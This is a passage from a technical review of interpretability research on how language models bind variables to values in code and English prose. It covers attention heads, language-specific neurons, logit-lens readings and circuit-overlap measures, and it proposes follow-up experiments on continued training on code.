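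They traced the final mechanism by changing the digit at the root of a chain and copying activations from the changed program into the original. In most programs, the new digit moved along the chain from one line to the next before reaching the query. Different heads in layers 6 to 9 did most of this copying, but head 3 of layer 8 served two links, which suggests that the links share a format. The evidence is weaker for four-link chains, where the signal disappeared after the second link.

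The residual stream works here as addressable memory. At the right-hand side of an assignment, it holds both the variable's name, which acts as an address, and its value. A later attention head can find the address and copy the value. Wu and colleagues found the values in 10 directions of the stream and the names in 26. Swapping only those directions between programs produced the predicted result 92% of the time for values and 87% for names.

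Simple classifiers trained to read all the variables' values from the residual stream at the ends of lines reached 31% accuracy at the best layer, counting only variables that had a value. The model apparently moves the values it needs to where they are used and keeps no readable record of the rest.

The old shortcut also survived: when the answer was on the first line, the first layer still moved the digit straight to the end of the program. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, the shortcut often failed, while the chain-following mechanism kept working on chains of up to 13 links. In the terms used here, this is extension, because the new mechanism handled cases that the old one got wrong. It happened within one training run on one kind of data, so the parallel to a base model moving from prose to code is only suggestive.

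### Variables feeding an existing adder

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a still smaller model, with two layers and one attention head in each. The model reads assignments such as `f 17` and then a sum such as `+ f 19 =`. Addition is modulo 59, so the answer here is 36. Each operand can be a number or a variable.

In the first layer, each number copies the name of the variable just before it, and the equals sign copies the names of the operands. In the second layer, the equals sign finds the numbers that carry those names and passes them to the MLP, which adds them. The MLP received nearly the same vector for a sum written with variables as for one written with the numbers they stood for. The adding circuit got 99.94% of number pairs right when run on its own.

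The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, and its lookup improved suddenly between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The lookup then passed its results to the existing adder. This is a clear case of a new skill reusing an existing component, but the training data included sums with variables from the start. The model also needed at least one two-variable sum for every five plain sums. Every variable was assigned a number directly, so the experiment did not test chains in which one variable is defined by another.

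In both small models, the representation of a value includes the name of its variable. The large models use this method too (the lexical mechanism), but they combine it with position and pointers. This may be due more to the training data than to any difference between code and prose. Exoo and colleagues inserted random padding so that their model couldn't rely on absolute position, and the distractors in the other study made position a poor guide beyond the first lines. A large model could still use order when reading a short script, and the Python dictionary task suggests that it does.

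### One example in both formats

Answering a query for `b` after the program `a = 5`, `b = a` takes two steps, and so does completing the English text "Ann has the key. Bo has what Ann has. Bo has the". The studies of prose mostly tested texts that need one step, so the traces below extend their mechanisms beyond the evidence. Only the chain-copying trace for the program follows a route that researchers have measured.

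| Mechanism | Program | English |
|---|---|---|
| Binding tags | The tag on `b` leads to the `a` on line 2. A second lookup must go from `a` to `5` | Bo's tag leads to "what Ann has". A second lookup must go from Ann to "key" |
| Positional | Points to line 2, which holds `a` but no number | Points to sentence 2, which holds no object |
| Lexical | Finds the line for `b`, with the same result | Finds the sentence about Bo, with the same result |
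| Reflexive | Works if line 2 has already picked up a pointer to `5` | Works if sentence 2 has already picked up a pointer to "key" |
| Copying along the chain | `5` moves to the `a` on line 2, then to the query | "key" moves to the end of sentence 2, then to the query |

Wu and colleagues' transformer might not follow the chain in this program, because the answer is on line 1 and the shortcut would apply. One would need a few unrelated assignments above that line to make the model use the longer route.

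A model could follow a chain of bindings in either format by repeated lookups or by copying along the chain. The nearest evidence for prose comes from a harder task by Feng and Steinhardt. The model reads that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, and must then name the colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B answered correctly about three quarters of the time, and swapping the tags cut this to about a quarter. A tag can therefore start a chain of reasoning, but the later step uses a fact about Paris rather than a second binding of the same kind.

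Code and prose differ when a value changes later. If a third line sets `a = 8`, `b` is still 5 in Python. A model that copies values along the chain gets this right, because the `a` on line 2 can attend only to earlier tokens and has picked up 5 before the new value appears. A model that looks up `b` and then `a` only at the query could easily return 8. In English, if Ann then trades the key for a ring, it is unclear whether Bo still has a key or has whatever Ann has now, so a late lookup can give an acceptable answer. If a base model used late lookups for prose, continued training on code would therefore push it to add a different mechanism.

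None of these binding studies tests that case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used each word in only one group, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether a variable could receive a second value. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied sequences of changes by having models work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Some models combined neighbouring swaps into larger reorderings and then combined those, which takes fewer layers than applying the swaps one by one. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then refined the answer in a similar way.

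Swaps are easy to write in code, as `a, b = b, a`, or in prose, as "Ann and Bo swap what they are holding". A swap keeps both values, whereas `a = 8` overwrites the old value of `a`. A model might use the same combining method for swaps and assignments, but the swap experiment doesn't test this.

Because of scope, a Python function can have its own `a` without affecting the `a` outside it, so the name alone doesn't identify the variable. The same problem arises in prose when a story has two Anns. Feng and Steinhardt come closest to testing this, with texts about Carol from Italy and Carol from Japan, who have different hobbies. Swapping the tags on the countries or on the hobbies reversed the model's answers almost perfectly, so the tags can separate two people with the same name. But those texts stated each Carol's country, whereas a program marks scope by indentation and by where a function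 begins and ends.

### Code and English inside one model

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B, a general model, that retrieve a variable's value across several arithmetic tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, they narrowed these down to nine attention heads and one MLP at the final token. The LLaMA-7B box circuit has 72 entries, but it also includes heads that work at earlier tokens, so the two counts cover different parts of the computation. The arithmetic result shows that tasks with variables share components, but it doesn't show that prose without variables uses them too.

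Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, directly compared binding in code and prose. They propose that frequent local patterns, such as `=` and `;`, dominate early training and delay the learning of links between distant tokens. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, these links formed sooner when the researchers masked the learning signal from the syntactic tokens. They report the same speed-up when they removed the most common function words from a small English binding task.

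Zhao and Du then looked at Pythia-1.4B at three points in its training, using code chains such as `a = 42; b = a;` and English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo." In English, attention pointed from each item to the one before it throughout training. In code, this pattern appeared later and was weaker. They suggest this is because code's syntax is a greater obstacle and Pythia had seen less code.

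The comparison can't separate those explanations. The prompts also differ in that the code chain ends in a number, while the English chain only equates names. Attention maps show which tokens the heads attend to, but not whether information from those tokens affects the model's output. The maps suggest that the attention patterns for the two formats developed on different schedules in one model, but they don't show whether the final model uses the same heads for both.

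Their causal test covers code only. They masked one variable name in a piece of Python or JavaScript, asked the model to fill it in, and then switched off the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable's use to its definition. These are the scores:

| Model and language | Intact | Eight binding heads off | Eight random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
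| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

In every row, removing the binding heads lowered the score more than removing random heads did, but Qwen2.5-Coder kept over 95% of its score without them. Either other heads can take over, or the model can often predict the name from nearby text. The large gap between the two models is weak evidence about the effect of continued training, because Llama-3.1-8B is not the base model of Qwen2.5-Coder.

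Zhao and Du also plot a model's representations of 26 variable names, and each name forms its own cluster. The caption identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the model for all experiments. The plot therefore can't be used to compare representations before and after code training. Whichever model was used, the plot only shows that it represents the names distinctly.

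Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to strengthen attention from English pronouns and other references to what they refer to. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, rose about three points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. A similar training method therefore helps in both code and English. Because the fine-tuning data for this test were English, the result isn't evidence that code training improves English binding.

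### Copying a binding from English into Python

None of the experiments described above moves binding information between a program and an English sentence. The transfer test of Feng and Steinhardt could do it with few changes. The prompts should match in everything except format, for example:

| | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| English | Ann has 3. Bo has 5. Cy has 8. | Bo has |
| Python | `ann = 3; bo = 5; cy = 8` | `print(bo)` → |

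Both lists put the name before the value, and the answers are the same digits. Experimenters would measure the tags in each format, erase them from the Python prompts and add the English tags in their place. If accuracy returned to nearly its level with the original Python tags, the two formats would represent binding in the same way. Controls with no tags and with random tags would give the lowest accuracy to expect, and a control with tags from Python prompts that use different names would give the highest accuracy a transfer could reasonably reach.

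A second experiment would use the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, with longer lists and different orders in the two formats. Copying the last token's residual stream from an English question about Bo into a Python prompt should make the model output the value of `bo` if the lexical signal transfers, or the Python value at the position Bo had in the English list if the positional signal does. The positional signal could transfer easily because both formats list pairs in order, while the lexical signal could fail merely because "Bo" and `bo` are different tokens. Repeating the test with identical names in both formats would show whether the token difference caused the failure.

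Neither experiment would identify the attention heads involved. To do that, experimenters would copy the output of one head at a time from the English run into the Python run, and vice versa, then compare which heads matter in each direction. They would also need to test chained assignments and overwritten variables, where the two formats are most likely to differ.

Running these experiments in both DeepSeek LLM 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 7B would test the effect of continued training. If the English tags worked equally well in Python in both models, the code model would have kept a format shared by English and Python. If the tags stopped transferring to Python while Python accuracy improved, that would suggest separate machinery for code, provided that the tags still worked on other English prompts. If they no longer did, training might have changed binding in both English and Python, and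 the experimenters would have to measure the tags again in the code model before drawing any conclusion about the heads.

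## Neurons, attention heads and layers that serve code, English or both

A traced circuit explains one behaviour, but some researchers survey a whole model to measure which neurons, attention heads and layers matter for code, English or both. These surveys cover far more of the model than circuits do, but most show only where something is active, not what it does there. A *neuron* here is a unit inside an MLP layer. It computes a number, its activation, from the residual stream at one position, and that number helps set how much of a fixed vector the layer adds back to the stream.

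### Reading the middle layers as words

After its last layer, a transformer compares the residual stream with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and gives the best-matching tokens the highest probabilities. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

p(token | h) = softmax(LayerNorm(h) · W_U),

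where h is the stream at the chosen layer, LayerNorm rescales it, W_U holds the token vectors, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training. But it can read only information that lines up with the token vectors, so a layer may hold a lot that the lens misses.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese and code, into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. If most of the training text was English, the logit lens should tend to find English words in that space, whatever the input.

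They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. Especially in the middle layers, a sentence's representation was more similar to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences. They did not test code this way because equivalent passages of English and Python are hard to find. They found that even a function and its written specification often correspond too loosely to produce similar representations. Their evidence on code therefore comes from applying the logit lens to Llama 2 on short Python programs, and is narrower than their evidence on Chinese.

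They read the stream at 6,923 commas in lists such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. In the middle layers, it was closer to "and" than to the token that came next, and this reversed only in the final layers. "And" is a Python keyword as well as an English word, but so are "or" and "not", and both had lower probabilities. They also read the stream just before 540 function arguments. Up to the middle layers, it was closer to the argument's name in the function's definition, such as "end", than to the expression that the program supplied.

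To test whether the model uses this information, they took 159 calls of the form `range(n)`, which counts up from zero. They subtracted the token vector for "end" from the one for "start", scaled the difference and added it to the stream at the opening bracket, in layer 17. When the scaling was large enough, Llama 2 wrote the equivalent `range(0, n)` in up to 67% of cases. The words the lens finds are therefore connected to what the model writes. It is less clear that they are English, since "start" and "end" are also common in programs, as argument names and in documentation, and Llama 2 could have learned this use of them entirely from code.

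Wu, Yu and colleagues' result closest to binding uses COGS, the English sentences and logical formulas from Petty and colleagues' pretraining experiments. For 2,233 sentences with two names, such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they compared the sentence with its formula and with a copy of the formula with the names swapped. Both versions contain the same words, so they differ only in who did what to whom. The sentence was still more similar to the correct formula, except in BLOOM, an older multilingual model, which did little better than chance. The test compares prose directly with formal notation, though a formula is not a program, and success requires linking names to roles. It doesn't show that the same heads do the linking in both.

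In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to translation between programming languages in Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 581 snippets that exist in seven languages. Each prompt gave four short example translations, then a snippet to translate. At every layer, they sorted the ten most probable tokens into English words and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

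Neither group had a noticeable probability in the first half of the models' 32 layers, but both rose sharply from about layer 15, ahead of the correct token, which overtook them later. In one example, when Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, its middle layers produced "interval", "range", "until" and "ten", none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust.

English words had a higher total probability than the keywords of all the programming languages together. Some of this lead must come from the number of words counted, because a dictionary has far more entries than a list of keywords. List length may also explain why C++ and C#, which have some of the longest lists, had high probabilities whatever the languages being translated. Words that belong to neither the source nor the target language appeared before the right answer did. This order is harder to attribute to list length, and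 it fits a shared middle stage.

### Attention heads for types and for code

A shared space could come from shared heads or from different heads that write in the same format. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for heads that link a variable to its type, a simple form of binding, in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They kept only heads that attended most strongly from the variable-name token to the type token in every Python, Java and Go example. Each model had heads that met this test.

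North and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict a variable's type from the residual stream after these heads. In Llama 2 7B, a classifier trained on one of the three languages scored at least 95% on the other two. The lowest transfer score in any model was 72%, from Go to Java in Pythia. When they set the heads' output to zero in Llama 2, the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on Python fell from 100% to 55%, but that of one trained and tested on Java fell only to 85%. Other components evidently supply some of the type information for Java. Llama 2 7B, the base model of Code Llama 7B, therefore already used the same heads for this kind of binding in three programming languages. They did not test English, so we don't know whether these heads also link a person to a job.

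Llama 2 7B also has heads that specialise in code. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, measured how much each head and MLP layer contributes to the residual stream. If y is the sum of several vectors, the importance of one of them, z, is

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (sum of the proximities of all the vectors),

where proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0), and ‖y‖ adds up the absolute values of y's entries. A vector that makes up most of the sum scores high, and one that points elsewhere scores zero. This takes a single run of the model, and unlike patching, it needs no matched prompts.

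They applied the measure to general web text, code, sums and sentences in several languages. Some heads that were among the least important on web text became highly important on code. Different heads became important on sums or non-English text. For two of the code heads, head 17 of layer 19 and head 25 of layer 17, they used the weights that determine what each head writes to work out which tokens it makes more likely. The layer 19 head promotes tokens including forms of "return", and the layer 17 head promotes identifiers such as "filename" and words related to Java, Android and Apple software.

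Ferrando and Voita did not switch these heads off, so the heads' effect on predictions is uncertain. A head can add a large vector that later layers don't use, and a small contribution can decide the answer. Still, the base model already had heads that respond only to code, so finding one in Code Llama would not show that continued training created it.

### An induction head that leaned towards code

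Specialisation of this sort can begin during ordinary pretraining on mixed data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed it in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They trained it on part of the Pile, a varied text collection that includes code. Their measure estimates how exactly one head's weights must be set for the model to predict a chosen kind of data well:

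λ = nβ (average loss near the trained weights − loss at the trained weights).

The average is over small changes to that head's weights while all other weights stay fixed, n is the number of samples, and β is a scaling factor. A high λ means that these changes raise the prediction error a lot.

The model had two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Their values were nearly identical at the end of training when measured on the full training mix, but one head's value was significantly higher than the other's when measured on code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then ablated each head. For the head with the higher value on code, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

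Both heads still do the same basic job, so they divide the labour within a shared mechanism. The experiment shows that a head doesn't have to be wholly general or wholly devoted to code. However, the model is tiny, the researchers trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values, and the experiment had no separate phase of training on code.

### Neurons tied to one programming language

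To find neurons that serve one language, Kargaran and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active on eleven programming languages and on English Wikipedia. They rescaled the twelve frequencies to add up to one and computed their entropy,

H = −Σ p_z log p_z,

where p_z is the rescaled frequency for language z. H is low for a neuron that fires mostly on Ruby, and high for one that fires equally on everything. They selected low-entropy neurons for each language, about 400 in the main setting, and switched them off. A useful set should make the model much worse at predicting its own language and little worse at predicting the others.

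In Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues could mostly find a set of neurons for each language whose removal hurt that language more than the others, though this worked less well for languages that resemble others, such as Java and C#. In Code Llama 7B, only English clearly had such a set. They conclude that Code Llama's neurons for programming languages are highly shared, and suggest that its continued training may be the reason, a hypothesis they did not test.

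In both models, most of the selected neurons were in the lowest five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model prepares its output, and Code Llama had fewer of them there.

The entropy measure can misclassify neurons that serve only code. A neuron that fires equally on all eleven programming languages and never on English has an entropy of log 11, or 2.40, close to the twelve-language maximum of log 12, or 2.48. The method would therefore class it as general, even though such a neuron would be evidence of separate machinery for code. Switching off the English neurons harmed English far more than code, which is some evidence of separation. But the English sample was all Wikipedia, so these neurons may serve encyclopedia articles more than English in general.

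Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found the entropy method unreliable when they judged it by the programs a model writes. Switching off Llama 3.1 8B's "Java" neurons slightly improved its Java and raised its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 49.5%. Their own score also takes account of how much a neuron affects the model's error:

score(neuron, language) = average over code samples of |activation| × |gradient of the loss with respect to the activation|.

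A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other. They switched off each set in turn and tested the model on programming problems, with three attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved:

| Neurons switched off | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
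| C++ | 2,290 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| Python | 4,656 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Go | 315 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Active in all five languages | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12,087 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

Switching off 315 Go neurons, about 0.02% of the total, nearly eliminated the model's performance in Go and barely affected Python. The Python neurons were much less specific, since switching them off damaged JavaScript almost as badly as Python. In the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the Python neurons left JavaScript nearly intact. Switching off 9,400 of them cut the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but switching off 9,400 random neurons cut it to 54.9%, about two thirds of the same drop.

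Yin and colleagues describe the neurons active in all five languages as a universal set for programming. They did not test the ablated models on ordinary prose, so these neurons may be necessary for any text. Li and Subramani's results suggest that such experiments need an unrelated control task, which this one lacks.

They also looked for layers that represent what a program does rather than how it is written. One test replaced a function's variable names with random strings and compared the two versions at each layer. Another compared functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages. Similarity was highest around layers 8 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the researchers call *concept layers*. A simple classifier that predicts grammatical structure from the residual stream did worst inside those ranges, at layer 9 in Llama and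 layer 36 in Qwen.

As a practical check, they used the layers to detect pairs of programs that do the same thing. Detection was best at layer 9 in Llama, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82, and at layer 38 in Qwen, with 0.86. This strengthens the claim because a high average similarity could mean that all code looks alike at that depth, whereas detecting pairs requires telling matching programs from non-matching ones.

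### Two code models and the same list of constructs

If specialised neurons reflect the task, two models trained separately on code should develop them for the same things. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, a single-author preprint, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 58 Python constructs, such as `for` loops and imports, and 57 Rust ones. For each construct, Wilam ran prompts that use it properly and prompts that put its keyword somewhere else, such as in a comment or a string. If A is the set of neurons active on all the proper uses and B the set active on all the others,

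concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

is the share of A's neurons that respond to the construct but not merely to its keyword.

Largely the same constructs had a high concept fraction in both models. The rank correlation between the models was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The fraction peaked earlier in DeepSeek, around layers 6 to 7 of 32, than in Qwen, around layers 17 to 19 of 28, whichever language the prompts used. Both models also used some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. The shared portion was 53% in DeepSeek and 34% in Qwen for loops, and 15% and 4% for function definitions.

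The disagreement about layers is the less secure finding, because the method counts a neuron as on or off using a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Typical activation sizes can differ between models and between depths, so the same cut-off may not select comparable neurons. Wilam reports that for six Python constructs, DeepSeek's sets of active neurons were almost empty until layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layers 6 to 7 may be a ratio of very small numbers. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron counted as active. Linear classifiers could identify the constructs with over 97% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is available well outside the peak.

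Wilam ran ablations only on Qwen with Python. For four of the seven constructs reported in detail, removing the construct's neurons clearly did more harm to its proper uses than to the control prompts, and more harm than removing random neurons did. Two constructs showed this pattern marginally, and `break` did not show it. The rankings may agree because both models learned from code with the same grammar, and any model can easily recognise a keyword that rarely appears outside its proper role. The two models could therefore agree without sharing an algorithm, and their agreement gives no information about English.

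### Does a single picture fit?

A natural summary is that early layers parse the particular language, middle layers work on meaning that code and English share, and late layers turn the result back into the required syntax. The surveys support parts of this, but the locations don't line up neatly:

| Model (number of layers) | What researchers found | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Two heads important for code but not for web text | 17 and 19 |
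| Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (32) | English words and keywords become readable through the logit lens | From about 15 |
| Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Language-specific neurons | 0 to 4, and fewer at 18 to 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Concept layers | 8 to 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64) | Concept layers | 31 to 43 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (28) | Peak of construct-specific neurons | 17 to 19 |
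| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (32) | Peak of construct-specific neurons | 6 to 7 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept layers end about where words first become readable with the logit lens. These findings are compatible, because a layer can represent meaning before that meaning lines up with any token vector. The code heads in Llama 2 and the group of language-specific neurons in layers 18 to 22 are harder to reconcile with a shared stage, because they are in the layers where it should be. Shared and specialised parts seem to work in the same layers. This is possible because a head that serves only code can still write to the residual stream in a format that the rest of the model uses for English.

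The surveys also differ on how long the shared stage lasts. Yin and colleagues found that the similarity between programs in different languages declined in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In the same model, Kargaran and colleagues found that alignment, the share of snippets whose closest match is their own translation, kept rising until just before the final layer, where it averaged about 0.9. Both results can hold if programs become less similar overall in the upper layers while each one stays closest to its translation. If so, shared information persists well past the concept layers.

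Most of this evidence concerns sharing among programming languages. There is less evidence for sharing between code and English, and it comes mainly from the logit lens and the COGS formulas. A model could process Python, Java and Go with one set of components and English with a separate set, and still produce most of the results in the table.

### What the surveys leave open about continued training

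All of these studies examine models after training or, for the small transformer, during a single pretraining run. They show that finished models contain shared and specialised parts, but not which parts continued training created or changed. Kim and colleagues did compare code models with their base models, but only by their scores on the box task.

Comparing Code Llama 7B with Llama 3.1 8B is not a before-and-after test of continued training on code, because Code Llama descends from Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as Llama 2, and that alone could have given it more distinct neurons for each language. Wilam's two models don't provide a before-and-after test either, because neither has a confirmed base model.

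Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B are the best pair to start with, because published surveys cover both models, though with different measures. Studies of Llama 2 include work on code heads and heads for variable types, and logit-lens tests on Python, while studies of Code Llama include the neuron survey and the translation tests. Running the neuron survey on Llama 2 would test the suggestion that continued training made Code Llama's neurons more shared. If Llama 2 also lacked distinct neurons for each programming language, continued training could not be the cause of their absence in Code Llama.

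Running the attribution method on Code Llama would be even more informative, because each of its heads started with the weights of the same-numbered head in Llama 2. Continued training might have made the existing code heads more important, or it might have drawn in heads that had mattered mainly for prose. If it drew in prose heads, experimenters would also need to check whether those heads still matter for web text, and then ablate them in both models on code and on prose.

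## What overlap between circuits can and cannot show

Suppose someone traced one circuit on box sentences and another on Python assignments in the same model, and the two had a Jaccard overlap of 0.15. It would be hard to tell whether that was high or low. Researchers have compared circuit overlap with model behavior in arithmetic and grammar, and their results give some idea of how to interpret such a score.

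### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Models that usually solve 44 + 22 often get "forty-four plus twenty-two" wrong. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 base models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

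To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a copy that had its plus and minus signs swapped. They then scored each MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt by *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would do:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the swapped copy) × gradient of M.

M measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the original problem over its answer to the copy, on a scale from 0 (the copy) to 1 (the original). The method uses the model's own answers, so it also works in formats where the model is mostly wrong. The top 1% of neurons form the circuit.

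| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005, so these overlaps, though they look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, are 14 to 29 times what chance would give. Since the circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the digit neurons are also in the English circuit. Overlap was highest for English and lowest for Italian in every model. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, though the trend for Italian is not significant.

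A correlation across 13 models could mean that better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy. Comparing individual problems within each model is more convincing. For each problem written in words, the researchers added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. In English, these sums were significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models. Accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit was barely involved and higher when it was heavily involved, but even then the model could fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sums predicted correct answers in English about as well as the model's uncertainty over its next token did, though uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian.

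They also patched the digit circuit, copying its activations from a problem into a version of the same problem with swapped signs. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more likely to solve the problems on which this did most to restore the original answer. So neurons found on digits also causally affect answers to sums in words. But both prompts in each patch were in the same format, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons carry the same information in digits and in words.

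In one of their checks, a digit circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 correctly solved problems predicted success on problems in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. A circuit found on 400 wrongly solved problems did not (−0.05 to 0.11). The smaller sample may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that a circuit traced on failures, such as DeepSeek LLM 7B's on changed boxes, would be a poor reference for comparisons before and after training.

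### Low overlap within English

Chance is a weak baseline for circuit overlap, because any two tasks make some of the same demands on a model. A more useful baseline is the overlap between the circuits for two English tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) measured this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for each task was the smallest set of edges that reproduced 85% of the model's performance. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and the others tested its uses, such as recalling a capital city or saying what a box contains.

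The median Jaccard overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, and only 0.15 when both tasks tested form. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to are almost the same task, yet their circuits had an overlap of 0.43. The circuits for the box sentences, the sentences about Mary and John, and the questions about the colours of objects on a table had an average overlap of 0.27, possibly because each task requires the model to keep track of a situation.

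An overlap of 0.15 between code and prose, measured this way, would therefore be similar to the ordinary overlap between two English tasks. It would suggest separate circuits only if two English binding tasks overlapped much more in the same model, which the 0.27 figure makes unlikely.

The measured overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and the one for coloured objects 3.00%, so their Jaccard overlap could hardly have exceeded 0.24. In addition, every circuit included all the MLP layers. When Hanna and colleagues removed the edges that all circuits had in common, most of which connected MLPs, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The shared edges therefore explain only part of the overlap.

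Hanna and colleagues also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which tests how well the circuit for one task performs another. By this measure, the five tasks about form clustered together, which they had not done by overlap, while the group containing the box sentences became much less clear. They regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to edges that matter more, whereas overlap counts every edge in a circuit equally.

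### Language against arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied both measures to ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks posed the same problems in different notation, such as sums in digits and in words. Two required similar analysis of different material: identifying which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and which word heads the lowest phrase in "many students study". The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges. Rows are circuits, and columns are the tasks they were tested on.

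| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Formula parsing | Sentence parsing | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Formula parsing | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

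The circuit for sums written in words did sums in digits as well as the digit circuit did. Neither arithmetic circuit could do verb agreement at all, and neither parsing circuit could do the other's task well. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for arithmetic and language are "largely dissociated" and that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit.

The verb-agreement circuit reached 0.24 on sums in digits, 40% of the digit circuit's score, so some of its edges help with arithmetic, although the reverse is not true. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for writing out formulas in words scored 0.64 on sentence parsing, close to the 0.75 of the sentence-parsing circuit itself. Both tasks involve picking something out of the prompt, which may explain the high score. Kisako and colleagues also caution that low overlap does not necessarily mean strong independence, since a few edges may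 account for much of the performance on several tasks.

The comparison of digits with number words is the closest analogue to code and prose, because it changes the notation and keeps the problem the same. Its result favours shared circuits. But both versions sat inside the same English sentence ("The answer to ... is"), which a Python prompt would lack, and the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. The comparison of arithmetic with grammar changes the problem as well as the notation. Comparing Python loops with English stories would do the same, so a low overlap score would not show which change was responsible.

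### Seventeen versions of one binding task

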